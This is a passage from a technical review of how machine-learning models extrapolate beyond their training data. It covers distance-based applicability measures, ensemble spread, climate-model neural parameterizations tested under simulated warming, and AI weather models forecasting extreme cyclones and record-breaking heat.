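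Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this objection, showing that even for data along a one-dimensional path, the number of training points needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions through which the path bends. This doesn't contradict Bonnasse-Gahot's result, because he calculated the hull after flattening out the bends. Whether a point counts as extrapolation depends on the choice of coordinates, as with the arc and the angle.

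Compression can also mislead. Balestriero and colleagues used eight common methods to draw the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions, and the drawings did not show that every corner lies outside the convex hull of the others. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression at least preserved the information the networks needed to classify the images.

His results with 16 numbers are the most useful for a warning system because they allow a comparison between images inside and outside the hull. Distance to the nearest training image predicted correct classification better than whether an image was inside the hull. Images outside the hull but close to a training image were usually classified correctly, while distant images inside it were more likely to be misclassified. The two sides disagree about whether to call this interpolation, but neither considers the hull a good guide to accuracy.

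### The dissimilarity index

Meyer and Pebesma also use the distance to the nearest training point, which is large in a gap between clusters as well as beyond the edge of the data. They first standardise each input and multiply it by its importance to the model. To estimate an input's importance, they shuffle its values among the samples and record how much the model's squared error increases. The dissimilarity index (DI) is then

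DI = distance to the nearest training point / average distance between training points

Suppose temperature has a weight of 3 and rain a weight of 1, and the average weighted distance between training points is 5. A new place differs from its nearest training point by 0.5 standard deviations in temperature and 2 in rain. The weighted differences are 1.5 and 2, so the distance is 2.5, and dividing by 5 gives a DI of 0.5. A second place that differs by 2 standard deviations in temperature and 0.5 in rain has a distance of about 6 and a DI of 1.2. Without weights, the two places would have the same DI.

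Meyer and Pebesma set the threshold using cross-validation, which divides the training data into parts called folds and holds back one at a time. For each training point, they calculate the DI using only points from other folds. They discard values that exceed the 75th percentile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, then use the largest remaining value as the threshold. If those percentiles are 0.1 and 0.3, they discard values above 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

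The mask hides every place whose DI is above the threshold. Everywhere else, the distance to the nearest training point is no larger than the distances that occurred in cross-validation, so the cross-validation error should apply on average.

### Tests on simulated maps

Meyer and Pebesma tested this on 972 artificial mapping problems. For each one, they calculated an invented quantity across Europe from six climate variables, so they knew its true value everywhere. They sampled it at 25 to 100 random places and trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the samples. The error inside the area of applicability was on average about the same as in cross-validation, but the error outside it was considerably larger.

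The one problem described in detail has 50 samples and a quantity that ranges from 0 to 1. The DI threshold was 0.64.

| Predictions | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 0.08 |
| Inside the area of applicability | 0.07 |
| Outside it | 0.44 |
| Whole map | 0.10 |

These figures imply that the masked area covered only about 3 per cent of the map but contributed roughly half of the total squared error. The DI was especially high in the Alps and on the west coast of Norway. Its correlation with the size of the error was 0.71, or 0.62 without the importance weights.

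The index predicted the size of the error inside the area of applicability less well. Its estimates of the RMSE there explained on average only 21 per cent of the variation in the true error, even though the test was favourable because the climate variables completely determined the invented quantity. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker relationship in real problems, where much of the error has other causes.

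The mask also depends on how the modeller cross-validates. In another test, 500 samples lay in 50 tight clusters. With random folds, most samples had a close neighbour in another fold, which led to a low threshold and a small area of applicability. The estimated error was 0.019, and the actual error inside the area was 0.022. When Meyer and Pebesma held back whole clusters, the area was much larger, but the estimated and actual errors rose to 0.036 and 0.046. Both masks are valid, because each shows where its own error estimate roughly applies. But if a future climate differs from the training data more than any two parts of those data differ from each other, no choice of folds can show what error to expect there.

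### Counting neighbours

A single isolated training sample can make every input near it seem well covered by the training data. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues therefore counted how many training points lie within the threshold distance of a new one in *Estimation of local training data point densities* (2025). They used cross-validation to estimate how the error depends on this count, and compared the estimates with the true errors on two simulated maps. The estimates explained 74 per cent of the variation in the true error with random samples and 71 per cent with clustered ones. Estimates from the DI explained 57 and 40 per cent, respectively.

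On a real map of plant species in South America, parts of the western Amazon had a low DI but few similar samples. Schumacher and colleagues say predictions there may not be poor, because one sample may be enough where the number of species varies little with the environment.

These tests used random forests with up to 19 inputs. Distances become less informative when there are many more inputs. If an LSTM's 1,825 weather inputs were independent and normally distributed, two random points would be about √(2 × 1,825) ≈ 60 apart, with a standard deviation of only about 1. The nearest training point would be hardly any closer than an average one. Real weather inputs are correlated, so the effect is weaker, and weighting inputs by importance reduces it further.

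Another option is to measure distances between a network's internal values. Görgen, Heilig and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Area of Applicability for Deep Learning*, using satellite images from ten European countries. The error was about 9 per cent higher than expected for images their method accepted, and the increase was 18 to 44 percentage points larger for those it rejected, depending on the task. Cosine distance, which compares the direction of two sets of values but not their size, separated good from bad predictions better than ordinary distance in two tasks and worse in the third. A modeller would therefore have to test the choice of distance on each new task.

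### The spread of an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, often identical networks with different random starting weights. The spread is the standard deviation of their predictions. Modellers use it as a warning because the members should give similar predictions where the data determine the answer and may differ elsewhere. For example, the ReLU networks fitted to x² with weights of −6, −3, 0 and 9 on the third unit give identical predictions up to x = 2, but at x = 5 their predictions range from −5 to 40.

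However, the networks are not guaranteed to vary in this way. If a penalty on large weights pulls the third weight to zero in every network, they all predict 28 at x = 10. The true value there is 100, so every prediction is off by 72 even though the spread is zero.

*Exactness at Inference* reports a similar failure in trained ReLU networks. The true function was 1/r², where r is the distance from a central point. For r outside the training range, the average error was 2.42, but the spread of the members' predictions was only 9 per cent as large, because they all continued in similar straight lines.

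Members can also share a limitation of their design. LSTMs with similar upper limits on their predictions, such as those of Baste and colleagues, could agree closely on a flood forecast that is far too low. Faulty rain data would also affect every member. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that replace engineering simulations, notes that calculating the spread does not compare a new input with the training inputs. Tests are needed to check whether the members disagree about unfamiliar inputs.

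### Spread compared with actual errors

Gallant and Wilson (2026) ran such a test in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, using an ensemble of ten LSTMs for 269 catchments in western Canada. They trained the networks on data from 1980 to 2005 and tested them on data from 2013 to 2022. For different levels of flow, they divided the standard deviation of the errors by the ensemble's spread, with a small correction for the number of members. A ratio of 1 would mean the spread matched the errors.

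| Observed flow, compared with the catchment's training record | Errors divided by spread |
|---|---|
| Ordinary flows | About 2 |
| Above the 90th percentile | 5.7 |
| Above the 99th percentile | 10.4 |
| Above the 99.9th percentile | 14.4 |
| Above the highest flow | 17.9 |

Doubling the spread would correct for its size at ordinary flows but still greatly underestimate the errors in a record flood. Part of the gap may be measurement error, because gauges are less reliable at extreme flows. Grouping days by observed flow can also exaggerate the ratio, since the error depends on the observed value. But when Gallant and Wilson grouped the days by predicted flow, the ratio still rose, reaching 4.3 in the highest tenth.

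The spread was much better at ranking predictions. When Gallant and Wilson removed the predictions with the largest spread first, the error of the rest fell almost as quickly as if they had removed those with the largest errors first. But removing the highest predicted flows first, which requires only one network, worked nearly as well. Most of the ranking could therefore have come from large flows having large errors.

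*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) compared spread with error in networks that predict how a scene will change. For predictions one step ahead on familiar data, the rank correlation between the two was 0.56. It fell to about 0.2 at 11 to 15 steps. When predictions at all steps were pooled, the number of steps ahead alone ranked the errors as well as the spread did.

The spread of an ensemble's predictions can shrink as the error grows. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, trained networks to predict the energy of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite and graphene. They built four kinds of ensemble, each with 100 members, then stretched and compressed the simulated crystals beyond the training data. The spread rose at first, though more slowly than the error. Further out, it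 often levelled off or fell while the error kept rising.

Saturation of the tanh units, which Kurniawan and colleagues suspected as the cause, doesn't by itself explain the small spread far from the training data, because the units were also saturated on familiar inputs. A network with a different design behaved similarly. A small spread can therefore occur both close to the training data and very far from it, so it can't be used on its own to distinguish the two cases.

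### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

A large distance shows that an input is unfamiliar but doesn't show that the prediction is wrong. *Exactness at Inference* illustrates this with the function sin(x² + y²). The training points lay between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin and the test points between 2.2 and 4. Because the function repeats, someone who knew its formula could work out the answer for 56 per cent of the test points from values in the training data. These points were on average further from the training data than the others, and an ensemble's predictions for them were more spread out. *Exactness at Inference* concludes that both measures rank the points backwards.

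That criticism is fair if the question is whether the data determine the answer. But the ensemble hadn't learned that the function repeats, and its average error was about the same for both groups (4.43 and 4.21). A warning about all the distant points would have been justified for these networks, though unnecessary for a model that used the correct formula.

A model can also make a wrong prediction for an input similar to its training data, as in Reichert and colleagues' one-degree test, or when the true relation between input and output has changed. Meyer and Pebesma therefore describe being inside the area of applicability as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable prediction.

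Loritz and Gupta (2023), in *Extrapo… what?*, propose combining measures of how surprising an event is given the data and how surprising it is given the model. They aim to separate unusual events that a network can already predict from those that require more data and those that it can't predict at all. Unfamiliar inputs can also show where new measurements would be most useful. Meyer and Pebesma suggest sending field teams to places with a high dissimilarity index (DI), which makes sense even if the model's predictions there turn out to be right.

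## Climate-model components tested in a simulated warmer world

Distance measures can show that a future climate will be unfamiliar to a network, but measuring the network's error requires correct answers. Climate modellers can produce these by running the same climate model twice, once with today's ocean temperatures and once with the ocean warmed, often by 4 °C everywhere. They train the network on the first simulation and test it on the second. *CERA* (2025), a paper on making networks work in changed climates, calls 4 °C of warming a stringent test because practical uses may involve much less.

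### Replacing the clouds

Most climate models divide the atmosphere into columns 50 to 100 kilometres wide. A cloud may be only a few hundred metres across, so the models use formulas called parameterizations to estimate the combined effect of the clouds in each column. A more accurate but much slower method runs a small cloud simulation inside every column.

In *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*, Stephan Rasp, Michael Pritchard and Pierre Gentine trained a network to replace these small simulations and the radiation calculation. Their simulated planet was covered by ocean and had no seasons. For each column, the network received 94 values, including the temperature and humidity at 30 heights, and returned 65, including how quickly the air at each height warms and moistens. It was trained on about 140 million examples from one simulated year.

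With the network in place, the climate model ran ten times faster. Over five years, its average climate and heaviest rain closely matched those of the original simulation.

In the training data, sea surface temperatures ranged from 2 °C near the poles to 29 °C near the equator. Rasp and colleagues first made one side of the tropical ocean up to 3 °C warmer and the other side cooler. The model still ran stably, and average temperatures in the lower atmosphere stayed within 1 °C of the correct simulation.

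They then warmed the whole ocean in steps of 1 °C, and at each step calculated

error = Σ m·|T_network − T_simulation| / Σ m

where m is the mass of air in each part of the atmosphere and T is its average temperature. The absolute value stops warm and cold errors from cancelling. If 60 per cent of the air is 1 °C too warm and 40 per cent is 2 °C too cold, the plain average is only −0.2 °C, but this measure gives 1.4 °C.

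The network failed after 4 °C of warming. The band of strong heating along the tropical rain belt blurred, unrealistic patterns appeared near the surface, and temperatures were badly wrong, especially in the stratosphere. The sea surface now ranged from 6 to 33 °C. The formula that Rasp and colleagues used for ocean temperature implies that about a third of the planet was warmer than any place in the training data.

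Conversely, a network trained only on the warmer simulation worked at the equator of the cooler planet but failed near the poles, where about a quarter of the surface was colder than 6 °C.

Rasp and colleagues trained another network on half a year from each simulation. It performed well in both climates and in the climates between them, which were not in its training data. The amount of data was the same as before, so the improvement came from covering a wider range of climates.

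### Inputs that change less with warming

A network that learns only from observations can't train on a warmer climate. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Tom Beucler and colleagues changed the inputs so that their values would be similar in the current and warmer climates.

The most important change was to humidity. Specific humidity, q, is the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air. Relative humidity divides it by the largest amount the air can hold at its temperature and pressure:

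relative humidity = q / q_sat, with q_sat ≈ 0.622 × e(T) / p

Here p is the air pressure in kilopascals and e(T) is the saturation vapour pressure, as in the Hamon formula. At a pressure of 100 kilopascals, this gives:

| Temperature | Largest possible q | q at 80% relative humidity |
|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 19.7 g/kg | 15.8 g/kg |
| 33 °C | 31.3 g/kg | 25.0 g/kg |

A training climate that never gets warmer than 25 °C contains no air with 25 grams of vapour per kilogram, but plenty with a relative humidity of 80 per cent. Relative humidity also directly measures how close the air is to forming cloud. A network that receives specific humidity has to learn the saturation curve, and it can learn only the part that the training temperatures cover.

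Beucler and colleagues also replaced temperature with the buoyancy of air rising from near the surface. They divided the heat that evaporation carries upwards by how far the air near the surface was from saturation, which leaves a quantity that depends mainly on the wind. This last change works less well over land, where evaporation doesn't follow the same rule.

They trained networks on an ocean planet 4 °C cooler than the reference climate and tested them on one 4 °C warmer, a difference of 8 °C. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted heating and moistening, in W²/m⁴.

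| Model | Error in the cool climate | Error in the warm climate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | 288 | 759 |
| Network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 |
| Network, changed inputs | 169 | 422 |
| Network trained on the warm climate, original inputs | 386 | 362 |

The two networks trained on the cool climate were equally accurate in it, so their scores could not be used to predict that one would fail under warming. In the warm climate, the network with the original inputs did far worse than a simple linear regression, and its error grew the longer it trained on the cool climate.

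The error of 422 is higher than 169 partly because the warm climate is harder for any network to predict. Even the network trained on that climate had an error of 362, so the error with the changed inputs was only 17 per cent higher.

Beucler and colleagues chose the changes by comparing the cool climate with the reference climate, so the results for the warm climate are a fair test of that choice. When they changed one input at a time in early experiments, changing temperature alone seemed to make predictions worse. It helped only once they had changed humidity too, so judging each change separately would have meant rejecting a useful one.

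The changed inputs helped less when the geography changed. On a cool planet with continents, they cut the error of the network trained on the cool ocean planet from 1,098 to 297, but linear regression had a lower error of 242. The network's error fell below that, to 224, only after Beucler and colleagues added standard techniques against overfitting, such as switching off random parts of the network during training.

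### Putting the network into a running model

The errors in the table come from offline tests, in which a saved simulation supplies the correct inputs at every step. In a coupled run, the network's outputs change the temperature and humidity of the simulated air, which then become its next inputs. This loop can enlarge or shrink errors, and an offline test doesn't show which. If the loop enlarged temperature errors by 1 per cent every half-hour, an error of 0.1 °C would grow to 2.8 °C within a week. If it shrank them by 1 per cent instead, the same error would almost disappear.

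Lin, Bhouri and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations*, used coupled tests to compare four sets of inputs. They trained 330 networks with each set, choosing settings such as the number of layers at random. They trained all the networks on one climate and tested them in a climate 4 °C warmer. Most of the simulations broke down before completing the planned year.

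| Inputs | Runs that finished the year |
|---|---|
| Specific humidity | 4.5% |
| Relative humidity | 13% |
| Relative humidity, plus north–south wind, ozone and the sun's height | 23% |
| Relative humidity, plus heating and moistening at the previous step | 14% |

Using relative humidity roughly tripled the share of completed runs, but the share remained low. Lin and colleagues conclude that such choices help but can't replace training on several simulated climates. They didn't test the other two changes that Beucler and colleagues proposed, which might have helped further. Random settings produce many poor networks, so these percentages probably understate a carefully chosen network's chance of completing a run.

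The offline scores predicted stability poorly. The networks with wind, ozone and the sun's height had larger offline errors in the warmer climate than those with relative humidity alone, but their coupled runs finished the year more often.

Germain, Balogh and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering*, had no stability problems. They used ARP-GEM, a French atmosphere model with realistic continents, and replaced only its formulas for deep convection, the rising air in tall storm clouds. About 90 per cent of the model's columns have no deep convection at a given time, so they trained one network to determine whether it occurs and another to calculate its effects.

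All the coupled runs lasted the full five years, even with an ocean 4 °C warmer than in training. With specific humidity as an input, the RMSE of average rainfall was 0.651 millimetres a day in the present climate and 0.976 in the warmer one. Using relative humidity instead reduced the warmer-climate error to 0.845. It also reduced the error in the heat the planet radiates to space, but increased the error in reflected sunlight.

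The stable runs don't contradict the results of Lin and colleagues, whose networks replaced much more of the model. Germain and colleagues warn that replacing other components as well could still make the model unstable.

They also found that offline and coupled results did not match. The version with the lowest offline error for individual columns calculated convection in every column, without first deciding whether it occurs. In the running model, it produced convection where there should have been none, and its errors in high cloud were at least as large as those of an older network.

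A network trained on the warmer climate worked better in the present climate than one trained on the present climate did in the warmer one. Present-day tropical air resembles some air outside the tropics in the warmer climate, but the warmest tropical air in the warmer climate is unlike any air in the present one. The network that Rasp and colleagues trained on a warmer planet failed at the poles, but deep convection is rare there, so a network that handles only convection probably needs polar examples less.

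### NeuralGCM in a warmer climate

Google's NeuralGCM calculates large-scale air movements with physical equations and uses a neural network for clouds, radiation and other processes. Its training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. No such reconstruction exists for a warmer world, so researchers can only compare NeuralGCM with physics-based climate models, which disagree with each other.

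The developers first tested the model with the ocean 1, 2 and 4 °C warmer, running it from eight starting dates at each level of warming. Six of the eight runs remained stable for 34 years at 1 °C, six at 2 °C and four at 4 °C. With 1 or 2 °C of warming, the response broadly resembled that of a physics-based model, although the temperature slowly drifted. With 4 °C, the response was very different and probably unrealistic.

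In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version that was also trained on satellite measurements of rain. They ran three 36-year simulations at each level of warming and compared the results with those of seven physics-based models. The table shows the average response per degree of ocean warming.

| Quantity | Physics-based models, 4 °C | NeuralGCM, 2 °C | NeuralGCM, 4 °C |
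|---|---|---|---|
| Warming of air near the surface | 1.05 °C | 0.97 °C | 0.75 °C |
| Increase in rain | 3.4% | 4.2% | 4.1% |

The newer version of NeuralGCM no longer fails outright at 4 °C, but its near-surface air warms by only 3.0 °C, compared with 4.2 °C in the physics-based models. Chen and colleagues expected less warming because NeuralGCM doesn't simulate how land responds, but that alone doesn't obviously explain why the gap is much wider at 4 °C than at 2 °C. In one-year runs at 4 °C, the air warmed by 0.89 °C per degree of imposed warming instead of 0.75 °C, so part of the gap may develop slowly.

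The global averages also hide regional errors. In the physics-based models, the belt of strong westerly winds in the southern hemisphere moved 0.38 degrees of latitude towards the pole for each degree of warming, whereas in NeuralGCM it moved 0.64 degrees towards the equator.

NeuralGCM cooled the air high above the tropics far too much. In the training record, the lower stratosphere cooled as the ocean warmed, mainly because carbon dioxide increased and ozone declined. NeuralGCM receives neither gas as an input, so Chen and colleagues think it learned to link the cooling to the ocean's warmth. The Great Lakes LSTM's use of temperature as a substitute for sunlight may be a similar error.

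In *AIMIP Phase 1*, a comparison of eight AI climate models, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) excluded carbon dioxide as an input because its concentration rises so steadily that a network can use it as a clock and memorise when events such as major El Niños happened. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) explains that researchers therefore use a uniformly warmer ocean to judge how these models would handle a future climate. This test leaves out the direct effects of carbon dioxide, including its cooling of the stratosphere.

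Henn and colleagues tested eight climate models, two of them versions of NeuralGCM. The models simulated the climate since 1979 about as well as a conventional model, though some underestimated the warming. When the researchers warmed the simulated ocean by 2 or 4 °C, the models' predictions diverged, so at least some of them must be wrong.

### Small changes in a large error

Emulators are networks that imitate a whole climate model, predicting temperature and rain directly from emissions. In *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained three emulators only on simulations of 1850 to 2014. They then tested the emulators on low- and high-emission scenarios up to 2100, which include conditions outside the range of the historical data ("no-analog" conditions).

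The largest increase in error was 8.44 per cent, for rain in the high-emission scenario. For temperature, the errors of two of the networks fell slightly. The error of a U-Net rose far more in the 2025 study by Navarro, Li and colleagues.

But the new networks were inaccurate even on historical data, with errors between 0.8 and 1.1, while the best emulators achieve 0.2 to 0.3. The 8.44 per cent increase was from 0.793 to 0.860. An emulator whose error doubled from 0.25 to 0.5 would look far less robust by this measure, yet its predictions for the future would be much better. Agana Navarro and colleagues acknowledge the high errors and present the percentages only as a measure of relative sensitivity.

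ClimaX, the most accurate of the three, had been trained on a large archive of historical climate simulations. It may therefore have had an advantage from earlier exposure to the climate models used in the test, but its error still increased the most.

### Local temperatures from coarse projections

Global projections are too coarse to distinguish a valley from the mountain next to it. Statistical downscaling estimates local conditions from these projections, using a relation learned from past weather. Hernanz, García-Valero and colleagues (2022), in *A critical view on the suitability of machine learning techniques*, tested this method on daily maximum temperatures in Spain, with the air temperature roughly 1.5 kilometres up as the only input.

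When the days were divided at random between training and testing, linear regression and two neural networks all had errors of about 2.5 °C. When the models were instead trained on the 60 per cent of days with the coolest air aloft and tested on the rest, the error rose to 3.3 °C for the regression, 6.1 °C for the ReLU network and 7.7 °C for the one with saturating units.

No real climate would change so abruptly, so Hernanz and colleagues also shifted the test temperatures upwards by smaller amounts. With a shift of one standard deviation, errors increased by up to 19 per cent for the ReLU network and 63 per cent for the saturating one. No observations existed for the shifted days, so they measured errors against the straight line from the regression. This favours a ReLU network, which also continues in a straight line.

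*Can ML-based statistical downscaling models reliably extrapolate into the future?* (Ivanov, Fuentes Franco and Koenigk, 2026) compares a network for Europe, trained on past weather, with a detailed regional climate model. The network matched the regional model well in a low-emission scenario. In a high-emission scenario, the two began to differ once the region was about 2 °C warmer than in the training data, typically between 2060 and 2080. The differences were largest in summer. Adding some simulated future data to the training set greatly improved the network's predictions.

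### What training on a warmer simulation adds

Training on several climates has worked for clouds and for local temperatures, but the climates have to cover a wide enough range. Scher and Messori (2019), in *Generalization properties of feed-forward neural networks trained on Lorenz systems*, studied networks trained on very simple models of the atmosphere. One of these models consists of 40 points around a circle, with a constant that sets how strongly an outside force drives them. Even when the networks received this constant as an input, they learned its effect only if it varied over a fairly large range in training. The constant's influence from one step to the next is small compared with the system's ordinary variation, so a narrow range gives a network little to learn from.

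Nobody has exact equations for clouds in a warmer world, as Scher and Messori had for their system. Rasp and colleagues used small cloud simulations with columns 4 kilometres wide. Simulating low clouds, which strongly affect how much the planet warms, requires a resolution of a few hundred metres, so a network can reproduce the simulation's errors in them. Germain and colleagues took their correct answers from the conventional convection formulas that the network replaced, so their test can't show whether those formulas hold in a warmer climate.

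With a warmer simulation in its training data, the network no longer has to extrapolate to that climate, but its predictions there depend on the simulator's accuracy. Hernanz and colleagues describe agreement with simulated future observations as a necessary but not sufficient condition, and necessary only for quantities that the simulator represents realistically.

These tests also fix the ocean temperature in advance. They check how rain, wind and air temperature respond to a given amount of ocean warming, but not how much the ocean would warm for a given amount of carbon dioxide. That warming depends partly on clouds, which affect how much sunlight reaches the ocean. A small error in the simulated clouds might have little effect while the ocean temperature is fixed, but could change the projected warming once the ocean temperature can change.

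## Training without the strongest storms or the warmest years

Tests in a simulated warmer world depend on the simulator for the correct answers. Researchers can also test extrapolation on real records. They remove the strongest storms, the largest floods or the warmest years from the training data, train a network on the rest, and compare its predictions with the records they removed.

Hydrologists call this a differential split-sample test when they divide the record by climate. With a 40-year record, they might train a model on the 30 coolest years and test it on the 10 warmest, whereas an ordinary split would leave warm and cool years in both sets. In *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026) credit the test to Klemeš (1986) and use it to compare three kinds of river model.

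A lower score in the warm years doesn't by itself show that the network failed to extrapolate. Those years may be harder to predict, as the warm climate was for the cloud networks of Beucler and colleagues. Researchers therefore need to compare the network with a second copy trained on data that include similar years, or at least with a different model trained on the same years.

### A weather network trained without strong cyclones

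In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained copies of FourCastNet, a network that predicts the world's weather in six-hour steps, on data without strong tropical cyclones. The missing storms stood in for "gray swans", events that are physically possible but too rare to appear in the record.

Sun and colleagues took global snapshots from ERA5 for 1979 to 2015 and removed every one in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this excluded roughly the storms of Category 3 to 5, the upper part of the five-step hurricane scale. It also removed a quarter of all the snapshots, including the ordinary weather in them. For comparison, they trained copies of the model on a set of the same size from which they had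 removed other snapshots at random.

They trained five networks on each of five training sets, then tested them on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They call these Category 5 storms. ERA5 underestimates the strength of cyclones, so the true number of Category 5 storms was higher.

| Snapshots removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
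|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, keeping all strong cyclones | About the same |
| All with strong tropical cyclones | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Only those with strong western Pacific cyclones | Pacific storms strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Only those with strong North Atlantic cyclones | Atlantic storms strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |

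In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 kilometres per hour within a day. The networks trained on strong cyclones predicted this intensification about a day late, but the storm reached Category 5 in almost all of their 255 forecasts. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones, the storm weakened at first and then slowly recovered. Its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days, so anyone relying on those forecasts would have prepared for a much weaker hurricane.

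The same happened across the 20 storms. When a forecast began while the storm was still weak, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted some strengthening on the first day, but the strengthening slowed sharply near the 988 hPa cut-off. When the storm was already stronger than any in training, they predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulated weather had become unstable.

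By the usual scores, the networks trained with and without strong cyclones were about equally accurate for global weather, for Category 1 and 2 storms, and for the paths of the strongest storms. A cyclone's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not unusual.

### Strong storms in other places

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics. Those storms didn't help the network with Category 5 cyclones, probably because they work differently. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from the heat of condensing water, and its winds are strongest near the centre. Storms at higher latitudes get theirs from the contrast between warm and cold air, and often have low pressure without strong winds. A range flag on pressure alone would have classed the Category 5 storms as familiar.

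Training on strong tropical cyclones from one ocean helped the networks forecast them in another. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the networks trained without strong cyclones from that ocean did about as well as those trained on all the data. This surprised Sun and colleagues because the inputs indirectly reveal the location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean. The forecasts were still worse on average, perhaps because fewer strong storms remained in training. About half of the removed cases came from the western Pacific and only 9 per cent from the North Atlantic.

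Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. Above the layer of air slowed by friction with the surface, the pressure difference that pulls air towards a cyclone's centre roughly balances the forces that push it outwards:

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f·V

Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the cyclone's centre, V the wind speed around it, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a term for the Earth's rotation. For a wind of 50 metres per second, 50 kilometres from the centre and at a latitude of 20 degrees, Z must rise by about 5.4 metres per kilometre outwards. The cyclones in ERA5 satisfied the equation, but the forecasts violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not the training data had included strong cyclones. So this check would not have distinguished the networks that could predict Category 5 storms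 from those that couldn't.

The experiment covers one network and one kind of storm. Sun and colleagues expect other weather networks to have the same limitation because they learn in a similar way, but didn't test any.

A real storm later provided a less controlled test of three newer networks, GraphCast, AIFS and FuXi. In April 2024, Dubai and its surroundings received 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, according to ERA5. The highest value for that area in the networks' training data was 33 millimetres. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. FuXi predicted the storm, but with less than 33 millimetres of rain.

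The storm was unprecedented for Dubai, but similar storms with as much rain or more had occurred elsewhere in the northern hemisphere during the training years. Sun and colleagues call learning from such storms "translocation" and reserve "extrapolation" for learning from weaker local ones. They found evidence of translocation but none of extrapolation. This evidence is weaker than that from the cyclone experiment because they did not retrain GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms, which would have taken too much compute. Instead, they adjusted trained networks with modified data and examined which regions influenced the forecast.

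### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Researchers can test extrapolation without retraining a network by using weather that broke the records in its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for such weather in 2018 and 2020. For each land location and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest values from 1979 to 2017 as the records. They counted 162,751 record-breaking values for heat in 2020, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind.

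Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, a physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The networks were generally more accurate over all weather, except for Pangu-Weather's temperature forecasts. For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate at almost all lead times. The networks predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks have a systematic problem with extrapolation.

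In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) objected that the comparison was unfair. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one possible outcome. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 40 °C, and the record is 39. A forecast of 38 minimises the expected squared error, so the network never predicts a record in this case. A single simulation predicts a record half of the time, which is the right frequency even if it often picks the wrong days.

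Averaging explains the missing records better than it explains the larger errors. On the days that reach 40 °C, the forecast of 38 is always wrong by 2 degrees. A simulation that picks one of the two outcomes at random is exactly right half the time and wrong by 4 degrees otherwise, which gives a larger RMSE of 2.8 degrees. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage on record days. It may have tended to forecast temperatures that were too high, which would help it in a test that includes only observed heat records. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison for cases where both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, and HRES was still more accurate.

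Wessel and colleagues avoided the difficulty by comparing ensembles, which give a probability for each outcome. They tested two AI systems, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. They scored forecasts of records mainly with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if it occurred and 0 if not. Unlike an error calculated only on record days, the Brier score also penalises false alarms.

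In three-day forecasts of heat records, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21 per cent better. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, while 9 to 17 per cent were hotter than every member of the WeatherNext 2 ensemble. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded every member of the physics-based ensemble, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier.

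Part of this gap came from easily corrected errors. When Wessel and colleagues statistically adjusted the physics-based ensemble using its errors from 2018 and 2019, it missed only 9 to 16 per cent of the records. But its Brier score improved by just 14 per cent, because it now predicted records too often.

The result also depends on which data count as the truth. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational estimates of the weather at the start of each forecast. These contain 795,818 heat records for 2022, while ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. When they used ERA5 instead, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. The AI systems again did better when judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, although by a smaller margin. WeatherNext 2 was 10 per cent better at three days and 19 per cent better at three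 and a half days.

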